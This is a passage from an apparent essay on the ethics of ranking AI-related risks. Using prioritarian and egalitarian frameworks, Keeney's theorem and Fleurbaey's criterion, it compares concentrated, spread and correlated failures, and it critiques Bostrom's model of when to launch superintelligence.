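The regulator should prefer to prevent the concentrated failure, but only slightly, because a resident with a 90% chance of survival still has fairly good prospects. If the spread failure had 103 expected deaths, the regulator should prevent that one instead, whereas someone who refused all aggregation would switch only if it had more than 100,000. If 100 named residents were certain to die, their deaths would count as a loss of 100, twice as much as the same number of deaths spread over the population.

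*The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) uses a similar model in which each person either lives or dies. They find that the ex ante form gives more value to reducing a person's risk when that person is already in greater danger. They connect this with the "rule of rescue", the idea that people in the greatest danger should get help first.

When losses are judged ex post, each death takes one person from √1 to √0, a loss of 1. Someone with a probability p of dying therefore adds p to the expected loss. The total is just the sum of the death probabilities, as it is for a utilitarian, and it equals 100 for every failure.

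Neither form distinguishes the spread failure from the correlated one, because both depend only on each person's own prospects. Adler also examines a version that depends on whether people share a fate. It converts each outcome into the level of well-being that would be equally good if everyone had it, then averages those levels over the outcomes. With the square root, about 100 deaths in a million people are as bad as everyone having 0.9998 instead of 1, a loss of 0.0002. The correlated failure has an average level of 0.9999, a loss of 0.0001. A small chance that everybody dies is therefore half as bad as 100 near-certain deaths, because people who all die together are no worse off than anyone else. Adler rejects this version, partly because its ranking of policies can depend on the well-being of people the policies don't affect, including people long dead.

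#### Why Adler prefers the ex post form

The ex ante form at least puts the concentrated failure first, but it has a serious weakness. In an example adapted from Adler, a regulator can give Lillian and Maya 49 units each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 70 and the other 30. Each woman's expected well-being from the coin toss is 50, so the ex ante form favours it. But the square roots of 70 and 30 add up to about 13.8, while those of 49 and 49 add up to 14, so the regulator will judge the result to be worse than 49 each however the coin lands.

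Adler thinks this counts decisively against the ex ante form. An adviser who knew how the coin would land would always recommend 49 each, and the regulator can work that out in advance. The reply is that the coin gives both women better prospects, so refusing it to protect whoever loses means overriding what each of them may want. A utilitarian avoids the dilemma because the coin produces 100 units and the alternative produces 98. Adler shows that no form of prioritarianism can both respect everyone's prospects and always avoid options whose every possible result is worse.

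Anyone persuaded by Adler gives up the small preference for the concentrated failure and is back at a three-way tie.

### When the district is poor

So far, the residents have differed from everyone else only in their risk. Now suppose they are also poorer. Everyone is 40 and expects to live to 80. People outside the district get one unit of well-being a year, and residents get half a unit.

A resident who dies now ends up with 20 units instead of 40, and an outsider ends up with 40 instead of 80. The resident is worse off but loses half as much, so a utilitarian who adds up well-being rather than deaths must treat the resident's death as half as bad. An ex post prioritarian compares g(40) − g(20) with g(80) − g(40), and which death is worse depends on the curvature of g.

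| Priority for the worse off | A resident's death, if an outsider's counts as 1 | Concentrated failure, if spread scores about 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (utilitarian) | 0.5 | 50 |
| Square root (γ = 0.5) | 0.71 | 71 |
| Logarithm (γ = 1) | 1 | 100 |
| γ = 2 | 2 | 200 |

A mild prioritarian would protect the poor district last. Each unit the residents lose gets extra weight, but not enough to offset their having fewer units to lose. Their poverty raises their place in the ranking only when γ is above 1. If residents also expected to die younger than outsiders, γ would have to be higher still.

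Many people will find it perverse to value saving someone less because their life is hard. They could set γ to at least 1, or count deaths instead of well-being, as the original example did.

Harms other than death fit the critics' argument better. If a faulty benefits system takes 5 units of well-being from a resident whose lifetime total is 40, the square root of that total falls by 0.41. Taking 5 units from an outsider whose total is 80 lowers its square root by 0.28, so the resident's loss counts for 44% more. Whenever two people would lose the same amount of well-being, a prioritarian protects the one who is worse off. Death is different because people with better lives usually lose more by dying.

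### The social value of risk reduction

People in real populations differ in age, income and health all at once. To compare them, economists use the *social value of risk reduction*, which is the rate at which the social total improves when a policy slightly lowers a person's current chance of dying. If a filter cuts one person's risk by 1 in 100,000, it improves the social total by roughly that person's social value of risk reduction divided by 100,000.

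For a utilitarian, this value equals the person's expected lifetime well-being if they survive the year, minus their lifetime well-being if they die now. The ex post prioritarian applies g to lifetime well-being before averaging and subtracting. The ex ante prioritarian multiplies the utilitarian value by the slope of g at the person's expected lifetime well-being. This slope is larger for people with worse prospects.

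Adler used national data on incomes and survival to estimate these values for 25 groups of Americans, divided by five ages and five income levels. In the calculation, well-being each year rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar already adds more well-being for a poor person than for a rich one. The table shows some of the results, with the value for a 60-year-old in the poorest fifth set at 1 in each column. The prioritarian columns use the ex post form.

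| Person | Utilitarian | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20, poorest fifth | 2.8 | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| Aged 20, richest fifth | 5.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Aged 60, poorest fifth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Aged 60, richest fifth | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Among 20-year-olds, the utilitarian calculation makes protecting a rich person nearly twice as valuable as protecting a poor one. With γ = 1 the two are equally valuable, and with γ = 2 protecting the poor person is nearly twice as valuable.

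These differences affect budgets. Adler considers a policy that lowers the risk of death by 5 in 100,000 for only the poorest fifth of the population, with everyone sharing the cost equally. A utilitarian would spend up to $36 per person on it, a prioritarian with γ = 1 up to $63, and one with γ = 2 up to $118. If the policy protected the richest fifth instead, the limits would be $68, $66 and $67. Moving from utilitarianism to γ = 2 therefore raises the limit for protecting the poorest fifth from about half the limit for the richest to almost twice it.

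Age makes an even bigger difference than income. A utilitarian already favours the young, because they usually have more years to lose. *Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) shows that both prioritarian forms add to this preference. In one example, a single dose of a drug would give ten more healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. The gain is the same, but the 20-year-old would otherwise have a much shorter life, so a prioritarian gives her the drug.

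### Present harms against a catastrophe

The same formulas work for comparing a present injustice with a possible catastrophe. Suppose a biased benefits system will reduce the well-being of 700 residents of the poor district by 5 units each, and a regulator can either fix the system or remove a 1 in 10,000 chance that a million outsiders all die. As before, everyone is 40 and expects to live to 80.

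The benefits system causes 700 × 5 = 3,500 units of harm. The catastrophe's expected harm is 100 deaths at 40 units each, or 4,000, so a utilitarian would deal with it first. The ex post form with the square root reverses the order, giving the benefits system a score of about 286 and the catastrophe about 262. Critics of ranking by totals have this kind of case in mind, where the present harm has the smaller total but comes first because of who bears it.

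But a real catastrophe would also kill children. If ten-year-olds made up a quarter of the million, roughly the share of the world's population under 15, the catastrophe's score would rise to about 341 and it would rank first again. The score rises partly because children lose more years and partly because, on a lifetime view, they are the worst-off people in the example. A child who dies at ten has had only 10 units of well-being, while the victims of the benefits system still get 35 over their lives.

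### Bostrom's argument for building superintelligence sooner

Bostrom has long been associated with the case for preventing extinction, but his 2026 paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die.

His simplest model asks whether to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

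(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the assumed medical success. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the same calculation would justify launching only at a risk below 33%.

#### How long to wait

Bostrom's later models allow for the possibility that waiting makes the launch safer. In the basic version, everyone has a constant chance of dying each year until the launch. If people have an average of 40 years left, that chance is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. If safety work also removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, these assumptions justify waiting until the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year would then reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, most of whom would have survived a launch.

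The constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short wait. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is 0.76% of the world's population, less than a third of the model's 2.5%. At the lower rate, it is worth waiting until the risk has fallen to about 6%. For a wait of decades, the correct death rate would be somewhat higher, because the people now alive would grow older.

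In a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. He concludes more generally that developers should often move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for instance by driving the work underground or into the military.

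#### Why priority might favour speed

Bostrom then argues that giving priority to the worse off shortens the best timeline further. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. Someone who is dying can't wait ten years for better odds. If these people's interests get extra weight, society should accept more risk to launch sooner.

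He anticipates the objection that poor countries have young populations, which might give the poor a reason to wait. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Counting the years that people of all ages have left narrows this gap but does not close it, so he thinks the poor can still generally expect to die sooner.

Whether the old count as worse off is harder to settle, and Bostrom considers four ways to decide.

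- If what matters is how many years people have left, the old are worse off, which favours an earlier launch.
- If it is how many years they have already had, the young are worse off, which favours a later one.
- If it is the total length of their lives, people of around 80 come out worst in rich countries, because younger people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. This again favours an earlier launch, though the effect in poor countries is unclear.
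- If a life is full at about 70 and further years add little, the young have much more to lose. The best launch date is then significantly later.

Bostrom rejects the idea of a full life. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He also rejects counting only the years already lived. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that lets them live to 50, he doesn't think the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it.

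Bostrom's treatment of total lifespan differs from the priority for the young that Adler and colleagues found because he expects medicine to improve so much that people born later will live longer. Adler and colleagues compare two people with the same chance of surviving each year of life, so the older one, who has already survived some of those years, can expect a longer life overall. If medical progress stalls, total lifespan becomes a reason for giving priority to the young.

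#### The ex post form points towards caution

Bostrom argues for the effect of priority but doesn't calculate it. A small example shows that the form of prioritarianism can matter more than who counts as worse off. Suppose that without a launch, a ten-year-old would live to 80 and a 70-year-old to 85. A successful launch gives each of them 1,400 more years, a failed one kills both immediately, and well-being is the number of years lived. The table shows the highest risk of failure at which launching now is better than never launching, judged ex post.

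| Priority for the worse off | Ten-year-old alone | 70-year-old alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (utilitarian) | 95% | 99% | 97% |
| Square root (γ = 0.5) | 83% | 97% | 90% |
| Logarithm (γ = 1) | 58% | 94% | 72% |
| γ = 2 | 12% | 81% | 20% |

The stronger the priority, the less risk is acceptable. If a launch fails, the child lives only ten years, the worst result anyone in the example could have, and the ex post form gives that possibility great weight. If society never launches, the 70-year-old still lives to 85. The centuries that a success would add count for little because they go to people who have already lived a long time.

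The ex ante form hardly changes the utilitarian answer. With γ = 2, it lowers the joint figure only from 97% to 96%, because it uses each person's average prospects, and the 1,400 years dominate that average. When Bostrom assumes that each extra year of life is worth less to a person than the one before, the best launch date usually moves later. An ex post prioritarian has a moral reason to give each extra year less weight in the same way.

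The premise that some people are old, sick or poor is not enough to show that giving priority to the worse off favours moving faster on AI. The argument also requires either judging people by their prospects rather than by how their lives turn out, or the view that an 80-year-old with little time left is worse off than a child killed at ten.

#### Do the benefits reach the worst off?

The model assumes that everyone who survives the launch gets the new medicine. Bostrom notes that citizens of the country that leads in AI might benefit more than others, but he sets that question aside in the paper. His argument from priority depends on how the benefits are distributed, because the poor would bear the full risk of extinction whatever their share of the benefits.

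Suppose a poor person has 40 years left and, after a successful launch, a 10% chance of getting the treatment that extends life to 1,400 years. Without the treatment, they still have 40 years. Their life expectancy after a success is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years, so the launch improves their prospects only if the risk is below 77%. If the chance of treatment is 1%, the limit is about 25%. If they have no chance of treatment, the launch can't improve their prospects at any level of risk.

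These limits are still high because 1,400 years is such a large gain. But they apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. When waiting can make the launch safer, a smaller gain means that less is lost by waiting. Bostrom himself expects medical advances from slightly weaker AI systems to need clinical trials and then more time to spread around the world. A superintelligence might distribute cures much faster than people do, but someone would have to decide that it should.

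There are also safer ways to help the worst off. A donor can already save a life for about $4,000 with bednets, without risking extinction. A prioritarian who wants to help people who can't wait should compare an early launch with bednets and ordinary medicine as well as with a late launch.

#### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom says that he counts only existing people and sets aside the analysis that would include future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this restriction striking in someone whose earlier work helped found longtermism. He suspects that the restriction lets Bostrom publish reckless advice and then disown it as the result of one perspective. Häggström himself cares about future generations, whom the model leaves out.

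The restriction greatly affects the result. A year's delay would mean about 62 million deaths at the present death rate. With 40 billion future lives at stake, Thorstad's figure for a risk of 20% per century, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by about 1 in 650, counting each life equally. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of 100 trillion, a cut of about 1 in 1.6 million would be enough. Prioritarianism doesn't settle whether to count future people. Its basic formula compares outcomes that contain the same individuals, so it needs an extra rule for people who might never be born.

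Because the model leaves out future people, it also implies that a launch with a 20% chance of killing everyone is exactly as good as one that is certain to kill a randomly chosen fifth of humanity, more than 1.6 billion people, and extend the lives of the rest. Every living person has the same prospects in both cases. Yet few people would approve of the second launch, even though humanity would be certain to survive it.

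#### What people want and whether they agree

Häggström also objects that Bostrom looks mainly at what would benefit people rather than at what they want. He guesses that the typical person would accept less than a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support the guess, but Bostrom accepts something close to it when he notes that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan or die at once.

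Bostrom acknowledges that people care about one another. An old woman might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while a young man might prefer an earlier one for his parents' sake. Bostrom expects these concerns to roughly cancel out. For a prioritarian who thinks the old are worse off, they slightly favor waiting, because giving extra weight to the old also gives extra weight to their concern for younger people. This calculation leaves out what people want for generations not yet born.

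Häggström's strongest complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he thinks is probably too much to ask, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Consent matters especially for an argument made on behalf of people who are old, sick and poor, because they are among the least likely to have any say in when a laboratory launches its system. A majority vote wouldn't fully protect them, since younger and healthier people could outvote them.

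Giving priority to the worse off doesn't by itself favour present harms over catastrophes, or caution over speed. A prioritarian can fix the benefits system first if its victims are poor enough, or prevent the catastrophe first because it would kill children. Two prioritarians who agree on every probability can still disagree about when to launch a superintelligence if one is thinking of a patient who will die next year and the other of a child who might die.

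## Equal outcomes, equal risks and the avoidance of disasters

Prioritarians judge how badly off each person is without comparing that person with anyone else. Egalitarians do compare people, but they disagree about what should be equal. Some care about how people's lives turn out, some about the risks people face beforehand, and some about whether people treat one another as equals.

### Outcomes, risks and standing

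*Equality of outcomes* concerns what actually happens to people. If an AI failure kills 100 people in a population of a million, the outcome is very unequal, whoever the 100 are. *Equality of risk* concerns each person's chances before the failure. By that standard, a fault that gives everyone the same 1 in 10,000 chance of death is perfectly equal, but a fault that threatens only one district is not.

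*Equality of standing* concerns how people relate to each other. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) criticises philosophers for treating equality as a matter of sharing out goods and luck. Her main target is luck egalitarianism, which aims to remove, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own (*Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism*, 2000). Anderson argues that egalitarian political movements have instead mostly fought societies in which some people dominate, exploit, exclude or demean others. On her view, two people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions on principles the other could accept, and when they consult each other as a matter of course.

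On her view, Robodebt wronged people in a way that a list of losses leaves out. Officials demanded that claimants explain discrepancies that the government's own arithmetic had created, and continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against the method. Repaying the money makes the outcome less unequal, but Anderson holds that private satisfactions can't make up for public oppression. She also objects to schemes that make people present themselves as inferior to get help. By that standard, the settlement's fixed payment of A$1,750, which requires no proof of further loss, is more respectful than the larger payments, which require an assessment of the claimant's mental illness.

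The three kinds of equality give different readings of a system that harms one group and a catastrophe that spares nobody.

| | AI system that harms one group | AI catastrophe that kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Equal outcomes | Bad, because the group ends up worse off than other people | No objection, because everyone ends up the same |
| Equal risk | Bad if the group faced a higher chance of harm | No objection if everyone faced the same chance |
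| Equal standing | Bad if the people in charge treat the group as inferior or give it no say | Bad if a few people imposed the danger on everyone else |

Only the relational view gives an egalitarian much of an objection to extinction, and that objection is to the people who took the gamble. It would be just as strong if the gamble paid off, and it wouldn't apply to extinction caused by an asteroid. Häggström's demand that most of the world agree before anyone builds superintelligence fits this view well. But Anderson's theory is hard to turn into a ranking of risks, because it describes what citizens owe one another and gives no way to work out how many deaths are as bad as a humiliation.

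### The levelling-down objection

Suppose a hospital's software finds 95% of tumours in men and 80% in women. The hospital can't yet improve the software for women, but it could make the results equal by lowering the rate for men to 80%. Some men would die as a result, and no women would benefit. Anyone who thinks equal outcomes are valuable in themselves seems committed to saying that the change is good in at least one way.

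Philosophers call this the *levelling-down objection*. Anderson cites two versions of it. Joseph Raz complains that egalitarians would rather throw away goods they can't divide evenly than let some people have more, and Robert Nozick objects that they might hold back talented people when others can't reach the same standard. Extinction is the extreme case, because if a catastrophe had already killed half of humanity, killing the other half would make everyone equal again.

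Egalitarians can reply that equality is only one value among several. They can say that degrading the software makes the hospital more equal but much worse overall, because the men's lives matter far more than the gap. This position is consistent, though some people deny that a change that helps nobody could be better in any way.

Others change the principle so that it never recommends levelling down. Anderson reports that luck egalitarians of the time allowed inequalities that benefit the worst off, or at least don't harm them. They used a rule called *leximin*, which ranks options by how well off the worst-off person is, then by the next worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. Under leximin, the hospital should keep the better results for men, because worse results for men would do nothing for women. But leximin also lets the smallest gain for the worst-off person outweigh any loss to people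 above them.

Anderson's own view largely avoids the objection. If the hospital tested its software mainly on men because it didn't think women's health was worth the expense, missing more of the men's tumours would not show women any more respect. To do that, the hospital would have to collect the data on women that it had neglected.

### Keeney's theorem

Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that when people's risks are independent, a preference for equal risks conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes.

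Suppose one person has a 30% chance of dying and another has a 10% chance. A regulator can move 10 percentage points of risk from the first to the second, so that both face 20%.

| | Nobody dies | Exactly one dies | Both die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of 30% and 10% | 63% | 34% | 3% | 0.4 |
| Risks of 20% each | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.4 |

Equal risks make it more likely that both people die, so they must also make it more likely that nobody dies if the expected number of deaths is to stay the same.

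The general argument is short. Let the two chances of death be p₁ and p₂, with p₁ the larger, and let the regulator move an amount δ from the first person to the second, where δ is at most half the gap between them. The chance that both die was p₁ × p₂. It becomes

(p₁ − δ) × (p₂ + δ) = p₁p₂ + δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ).

The last term is positive, so the chance of two deaths and the chance of no deaths rise by the same amount. Bernard and colleagues call the new distribution of deaths *more catastrophic*. They define one distribution as more catastrophic than another if both have the same average number of deaths and anyone who thinks each further death is at least as bad as the one before would judge the first distribution to be at least as bad as the second.

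For any number of people with independent risks, the variance of the number of deaths (the square of the standard deviation) is

Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = Σᵢ pᵢ − Σᵢ pᵢ².

The first sum on the right is the expected number of deaths, which doesn't change when risk moves from one person to another. The sum of squares gets smaller as the risks become more equal, so the variance grows.

For the three failures, with 100 expected deaths each, the variances are:

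- Concentrated: 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 90.
- Spread: 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999 = 99.99.
- Correlated: 0.0001 × 0.9999 × 1,000,000² = 99,990,000, or about 100 million.

Moving from the concentrated case to the spread case shows Keeney's conflict, because it equalizes everyone's risk but raises the variance by 11%. The difference is small in practice, with the chance of 130 or more deaths rising from about 0.1% to about 0.2%. As long as risks are independent, the variance can't exceed the expected number of deaths, which is 100 here. The correlated failure gives each person the same risk as the spread case, but its variance is a million times as large. So for AI risks on this scale, whether people's risks are correlated matters far more than whether they are equal.

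Keeney also concluded that a regulator who cares only about the number of deaths and prefers equal risks must be "risk prone", meaning that they prefer the more spread-out distribution. In the two-person table, they would have to think the second death is less bad than the first. Hardly anyone wants equal risks for that reason, so it makes more sense to treat the fairness of the risks as a separate consideration that one can't work out from a count of deaths.

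An experiment by Keller and Sarin suggests that most people do treat it separately. As Rheinberger and Treich (2016) describe in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, 53 people imagined being a health officer with too little serum for 100 islanders exposed to a fatal disease. The officer could give everyone a low dose, leaving each with a 10% chance of death, or give 50 northerners a double dose and 50 southerners nothing, leaving each northerner with a 5% chance and each southerner with a 15% chance. Both options have 10 expected deaths, but the equal dose has a slightly higher variance (9 rather than 8.75). All but one participant chose the equal dose. Across the study, participants almost always preferred the options they thought fairer, so they were presumably seeking fairness rather than a larger disaster.

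### When people's risks depend on one another

Bernard and colleagues extend Keeney's result to dependent risks. Their main example has two people, here called Kofi and Lena, and eight equally likely outcomes. At first, Kofi has a 1 in 2 chance of death and Lena a 1 in 4 chance, and the risks are independent. A transfer of risk then gives each of them a 3 in 8 chance. The table shows who dies in each outcome before the transfer and in two possible versions after it.

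| Outcome | Before: unequal and independent | After: equal, and they never die together | After: equal, and they always die together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | Kofi | both |
| 2 | Kofi | Kofi | both |
| 3 | Kofi | Kofi | both |
| 4 | Kofi | Lena | nobody |
| 5 | Lena | Lena | nobody |
| 6 | nobody | Lena | nobody |
| 7 | nobody | nobody | nobody |
| 8 | nobody | nobody | nobody |

Every column has 0.75 expected deaths. Before the transfer, both people die in one of the eight outcomes. If they never die together after it, the risks are more equal and the deaths are less catastrophic, so Keeney's conflict disappears. If they always die together, the chance that both die triples.

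The exact threshold depends on the correlation between the two risks, ρ, which is positive when the two people tend to die together and negative when one person's death makes the other's less likely. The chance that both die is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

With chances of 3 in 8 each, this comes to 9/64 + ρ × 15/64. Before the transfer it was 1 in 8, or 8/64, so the transfer makes the deaths less catastrophic only if ρ falls below −1/15, or about −0.07. Bernard and colleagues prove that the conflict always remains when the correlation stays the same or rises. For larger populations, they show that the transfer can make the deaths either more or less catastrophic if it also changes how other people's risks depend on one another.

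New technology can easily raise the correlation. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better navigation system for cars, which makes accident risks more equal by compensating for bad drivers. But a single software bug could make every car crash on the same day. Similarly, replacing the different diagnostic tools used by hundreds of hospitals with a single AI model might remove the extra risk faced by patients at the worst hospitals, but one undetected fault could harm patients at all of them.

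A regulator can lower the correlation by making sure that different groups are not exposed at the same time. Suppose the million people in the worked example live in 1,000 districts of 1,000 people, and the concentrated failure comes from a trial that has to take place in one of them. If the regulator chooses the district by lottery, each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of living in it and then a 1 in 10 chance of death, so everyone's overall risk is 1 in 10,000, the same as in the spread case. The variance is still 90, so the number of deaths is no less predictable than before. Someone who wants equal outcomes will still object that all the deaths happen in one district.

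Equal risks are compatible with almost any pattern of deaths. If a killer chose exactly 100 victims at random from the million, each person's risk would again be 1 in 10,000, and the variance in the number of deaths would be zero. In the correlated failure, the same individual risks produce a variance of about 100 million.

Regulators often don't know which pattern they face. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* proves that when the dependence between people's risks is unknown, making the risks more equal makes the total loss more uncertain. In the worked example, a failure that threatens only 1,000 people can't kill more than 1,000, however correlated their risks are. If the regulator spreads the same expected deaths over a million people and their risks are correlated, up to a million could die. This is a difficulty for AI because nobody has much experience of how copies of one model fail when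 millions of people rely on it.

### Why equality of outcomes can favour the extinction gamble

Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, uses small tables to separate people's concerns about risk. Each table has three people, three equally likely outcomes and one expected death. In the correlated version, all three people die in one outcome and nobody dies in the others. In the "anti-correlated" version, one person dies in every outcome, but a different person each time. In the "focused" version, the same person always dies. These correspond to the correlated, spread and concentrated failures. The anti-correlated version can represent spread failures because Bovens thinks anti-correlated risks raise the same moral questions as independent ones.

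| If a regulator cares only about | Worst failure |
|---|---|
| Unequal outcomes | concentrated and spread tie |
| Avoiding catastrophes | correlated |
| Unequal prospects | concentrated |
| How much of a gamble each person faces | correlated and spread tie |

The last row looks strange, because someone who is certain to die faces no gamble. Bovens admits that it would be ludicrous to prefer focused risk for this reason if contaminated food threatened the elderly. He thinks it can be reasonable to give focused risk lower priority when people chose to take it. If base-jumping and urban cycling caused the same number of deaths, a government could fairly protect the many cyclists before the few base-jumpers.

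Ranking risks by how unequal their outcomes are is more troubling for anyone worried about extinction. If a catastrophe would kill either everyone or nobody, neither outcome is unequal, so by that standard the correlated failure is the least bad of the three.

#### Fleurbaey's criterion

In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) reaches the same ranking from requirements that seem hard to reject. If one option is worse than another whatever happens, a regulator should rank it lower. If nobody faces any risk and one option makes everyone better off, the regulator should prefer it. And if everyone is sure to share the same fate, the regulator should choose the gamble that each person would choose for themselves, since the population is then like one person taking a risk.

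Fleurbaey proves that anyone who accepts these requirements has to compare options by their *expected equally distributed equivalent*. This is the measure, mentioned earlier, that turns each outcome into an equally good level of well-being shared by everyone and then averages those levels. With a concave function g like the ones prioritarians use, the formula is

Σₛ P(s) × g⁻¹((1/n) × Σᵢ g(wᵢ(s))),

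where g⁻¹ reverses g, so it is the square if g is the square root.

If life counts as 1 and death as 0, using the square root gives the concentrated and spread failures scores of about 0.9998 and the correlated failure about 0.9999, as before. A higher score is better, so the regulator should address the correlated failure last.

The preference is quite strong. The correlated failure would be as bad as the others only if its probability doubled to about 2 in 10,000, which is 200 expected deaths. With the cube root instead of the square root, the threshold would be 300. So the more someone dislikes unequal outcomes, the more risk of killing everyone they should accept to avoid a smaller number of near-certain deaths. Bostrom's model treated a 20% chance of killing everyone as equal to the certain death of a random fifth of humanity. If the survivors fare equally well in both cases, the gamble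 is much better by Fleurbaey's criterion with the square root, at 0.8 against 0.64.

Leximin, the rule that avoided levelling down, has an even more extreme result when Fleurbaey applies it to risk. His version compares options by the expected well-being of whoever turns out to be worst off. If one person is certain to die, that figure is 0. If there is a 99% chance that everyone dies and a 1% chance that everyone lives, it is 0.01. The rule therefore ranks a 99% chance of extinction above the certain death of one person.

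Fleurbaey finds it especially intuitive that a hazard certain to kill someone is less acceptable than one with a good chance of killing nobody. He acknowledges that it is less intuitive to prefer a hazard that will kill either everybody or nobody over one that exposes people to independent risks. He attributes this to an "illusion" of catastrophe avoidance, in which people imagine that the disaster will also endanger later generations, even when an example includes everyone who matters.

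### Replies to the extinction gamble

An egalitarian can again say that equality is only one value among several, which limits how many extra deaths they would accept for its sake. But the three failures have the same expected number of deaths, so even a slight concern for equal outcomes ranks the correlated failure last unless another value counts against that failure. Bernard and colleagues suggest that policymakers who care about both fairness and catastrophes may have to weigh several criteria, and Bovens shows how to give each concern its own weight, but neither method determines what the weights should be. Someone who wants to make preventing extinction the first priority has to explain what else is bad about it.

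The obvious candidate is the loss of future lives. Suppose the million people are all of humanity and would have had 99 million descendants, and that never being born counts as 0, just like dying. Among 100 million people, 100 deaths lower Fleurbaey's score by only about 0.000002. The correlated failure still lowers it by 0.0001, because everyone either dies or is never born in the one outcome where it happens, so it is now 50 times as bad as the other two.

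This answer works only for someone who thinks that never existing is a loss. Fleurbaey's framework assumes a fixed list of people and has no rule for scoring people whom a catastrophe prevents from being born. Jecker and colleagues, who deny that such people are wronged, couldn't use this answer. The answer also doesn't apply to a disaster that kills a million people but that the rest of humanity survives.

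Adding people to the calculation also brings back Adler's objection that the ranking can depend on people who are already dead. Fleurbaey replies that this is less odd than it sounds, because in practice it would make a society cautious about gambles that might leave later generations worse off than their ancestors, much as advocates of sustainability recommend.

A different reply is that fair chances matter in their own right. The economist Peter Diamond compared giving a prize to one person outright with tossing a coin for it. One person gets the prize either way, so Fleurbaey's formula treats the two options as equal unless the well-being figures already include the value of a fair chance. Fleurbaey assumes they do and leaves how to include it for later work.

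A regulator who adds a concern for equal risk will rank the concentrated failure as worse than the spread one. The residents of the poor district can then complain about their 1 in 10 chance of death as well as the outcome. But this concern gives no reason to prevent the correlated failure before the spread one, because everyone has the same chance of death in both. Ex ante fairness therefore doesn't solve the extinction gamble.

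### Are deaths worse when they happen together?

People who are averse to catastrophes would prevent the correlated failure first. One simple way to express this aversion is to score an event that kills d people as d^a, with a greater than 1. If a is 1.1, 100 deaths score about 158, while the correlated failure scores 0.0001 × 1,000,000^1.1, or about 398. When one death toll is 10,000 times the other, even a slight aversion to catastrophes decides which risk ranks first.

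The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes a position like this in an example that Rheinberger and Treich discuss. One problem is certain to kill 200 people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and a third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Each has about 200 expected deaths. Sunstein would deal with the third problem first, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people would. He worries that governments would deal with it last.

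#### What people choose in surveys

Most survey participants don't seem to be averse to catastrophes in this sense. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen point towards accepting the more catastrophic option, three towards avoiding it, and three are mixed. In Jones-Lee and Loomes's study of the London Underground, 222 people compared 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident with the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate accidents were.

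The answers depend heavily on wording. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Under one, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die and a one-third chance that nobody would. When the question gave the number who would die, 78% chose the gamble, but 72% chose the certain result when it gave the number who would be saved. James Druckman later included both numbers in the same question, and 43% chose the certain result.

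They also depend on the type of hazard. Japanese and Swiss results might differ for many reasons, but Rheinberger and Treich aren't surprised that people showed aversion to catastrophes in a study of nuclear accidents and not in one of road accidents, which are familiar and partly under a driver's control. The road study implied a value of 0.84 for a, which would give the correlated failure a score of about 11 and the other two about 48. But the participants were thinking about accidents with a handful of deaths, so we can't tell from their answers how they would feel about a million deaths.

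Several other features make these surveys a weak guide to AI catastrophes. Most of them involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, the choices were hypothetical, and few participants had ever made decisions for a whole society. Some participants who seemed willing to accept catastrophes may have wanted fairness instead, as in the serum experiment, where the option with equal risks also had a higher variance. People in the road study also said that the authorities were responsible for repeated small accidents, but that a rare large one was more like chance. They might be less forgiving of a company that had knowingly built a dangerous AI system.

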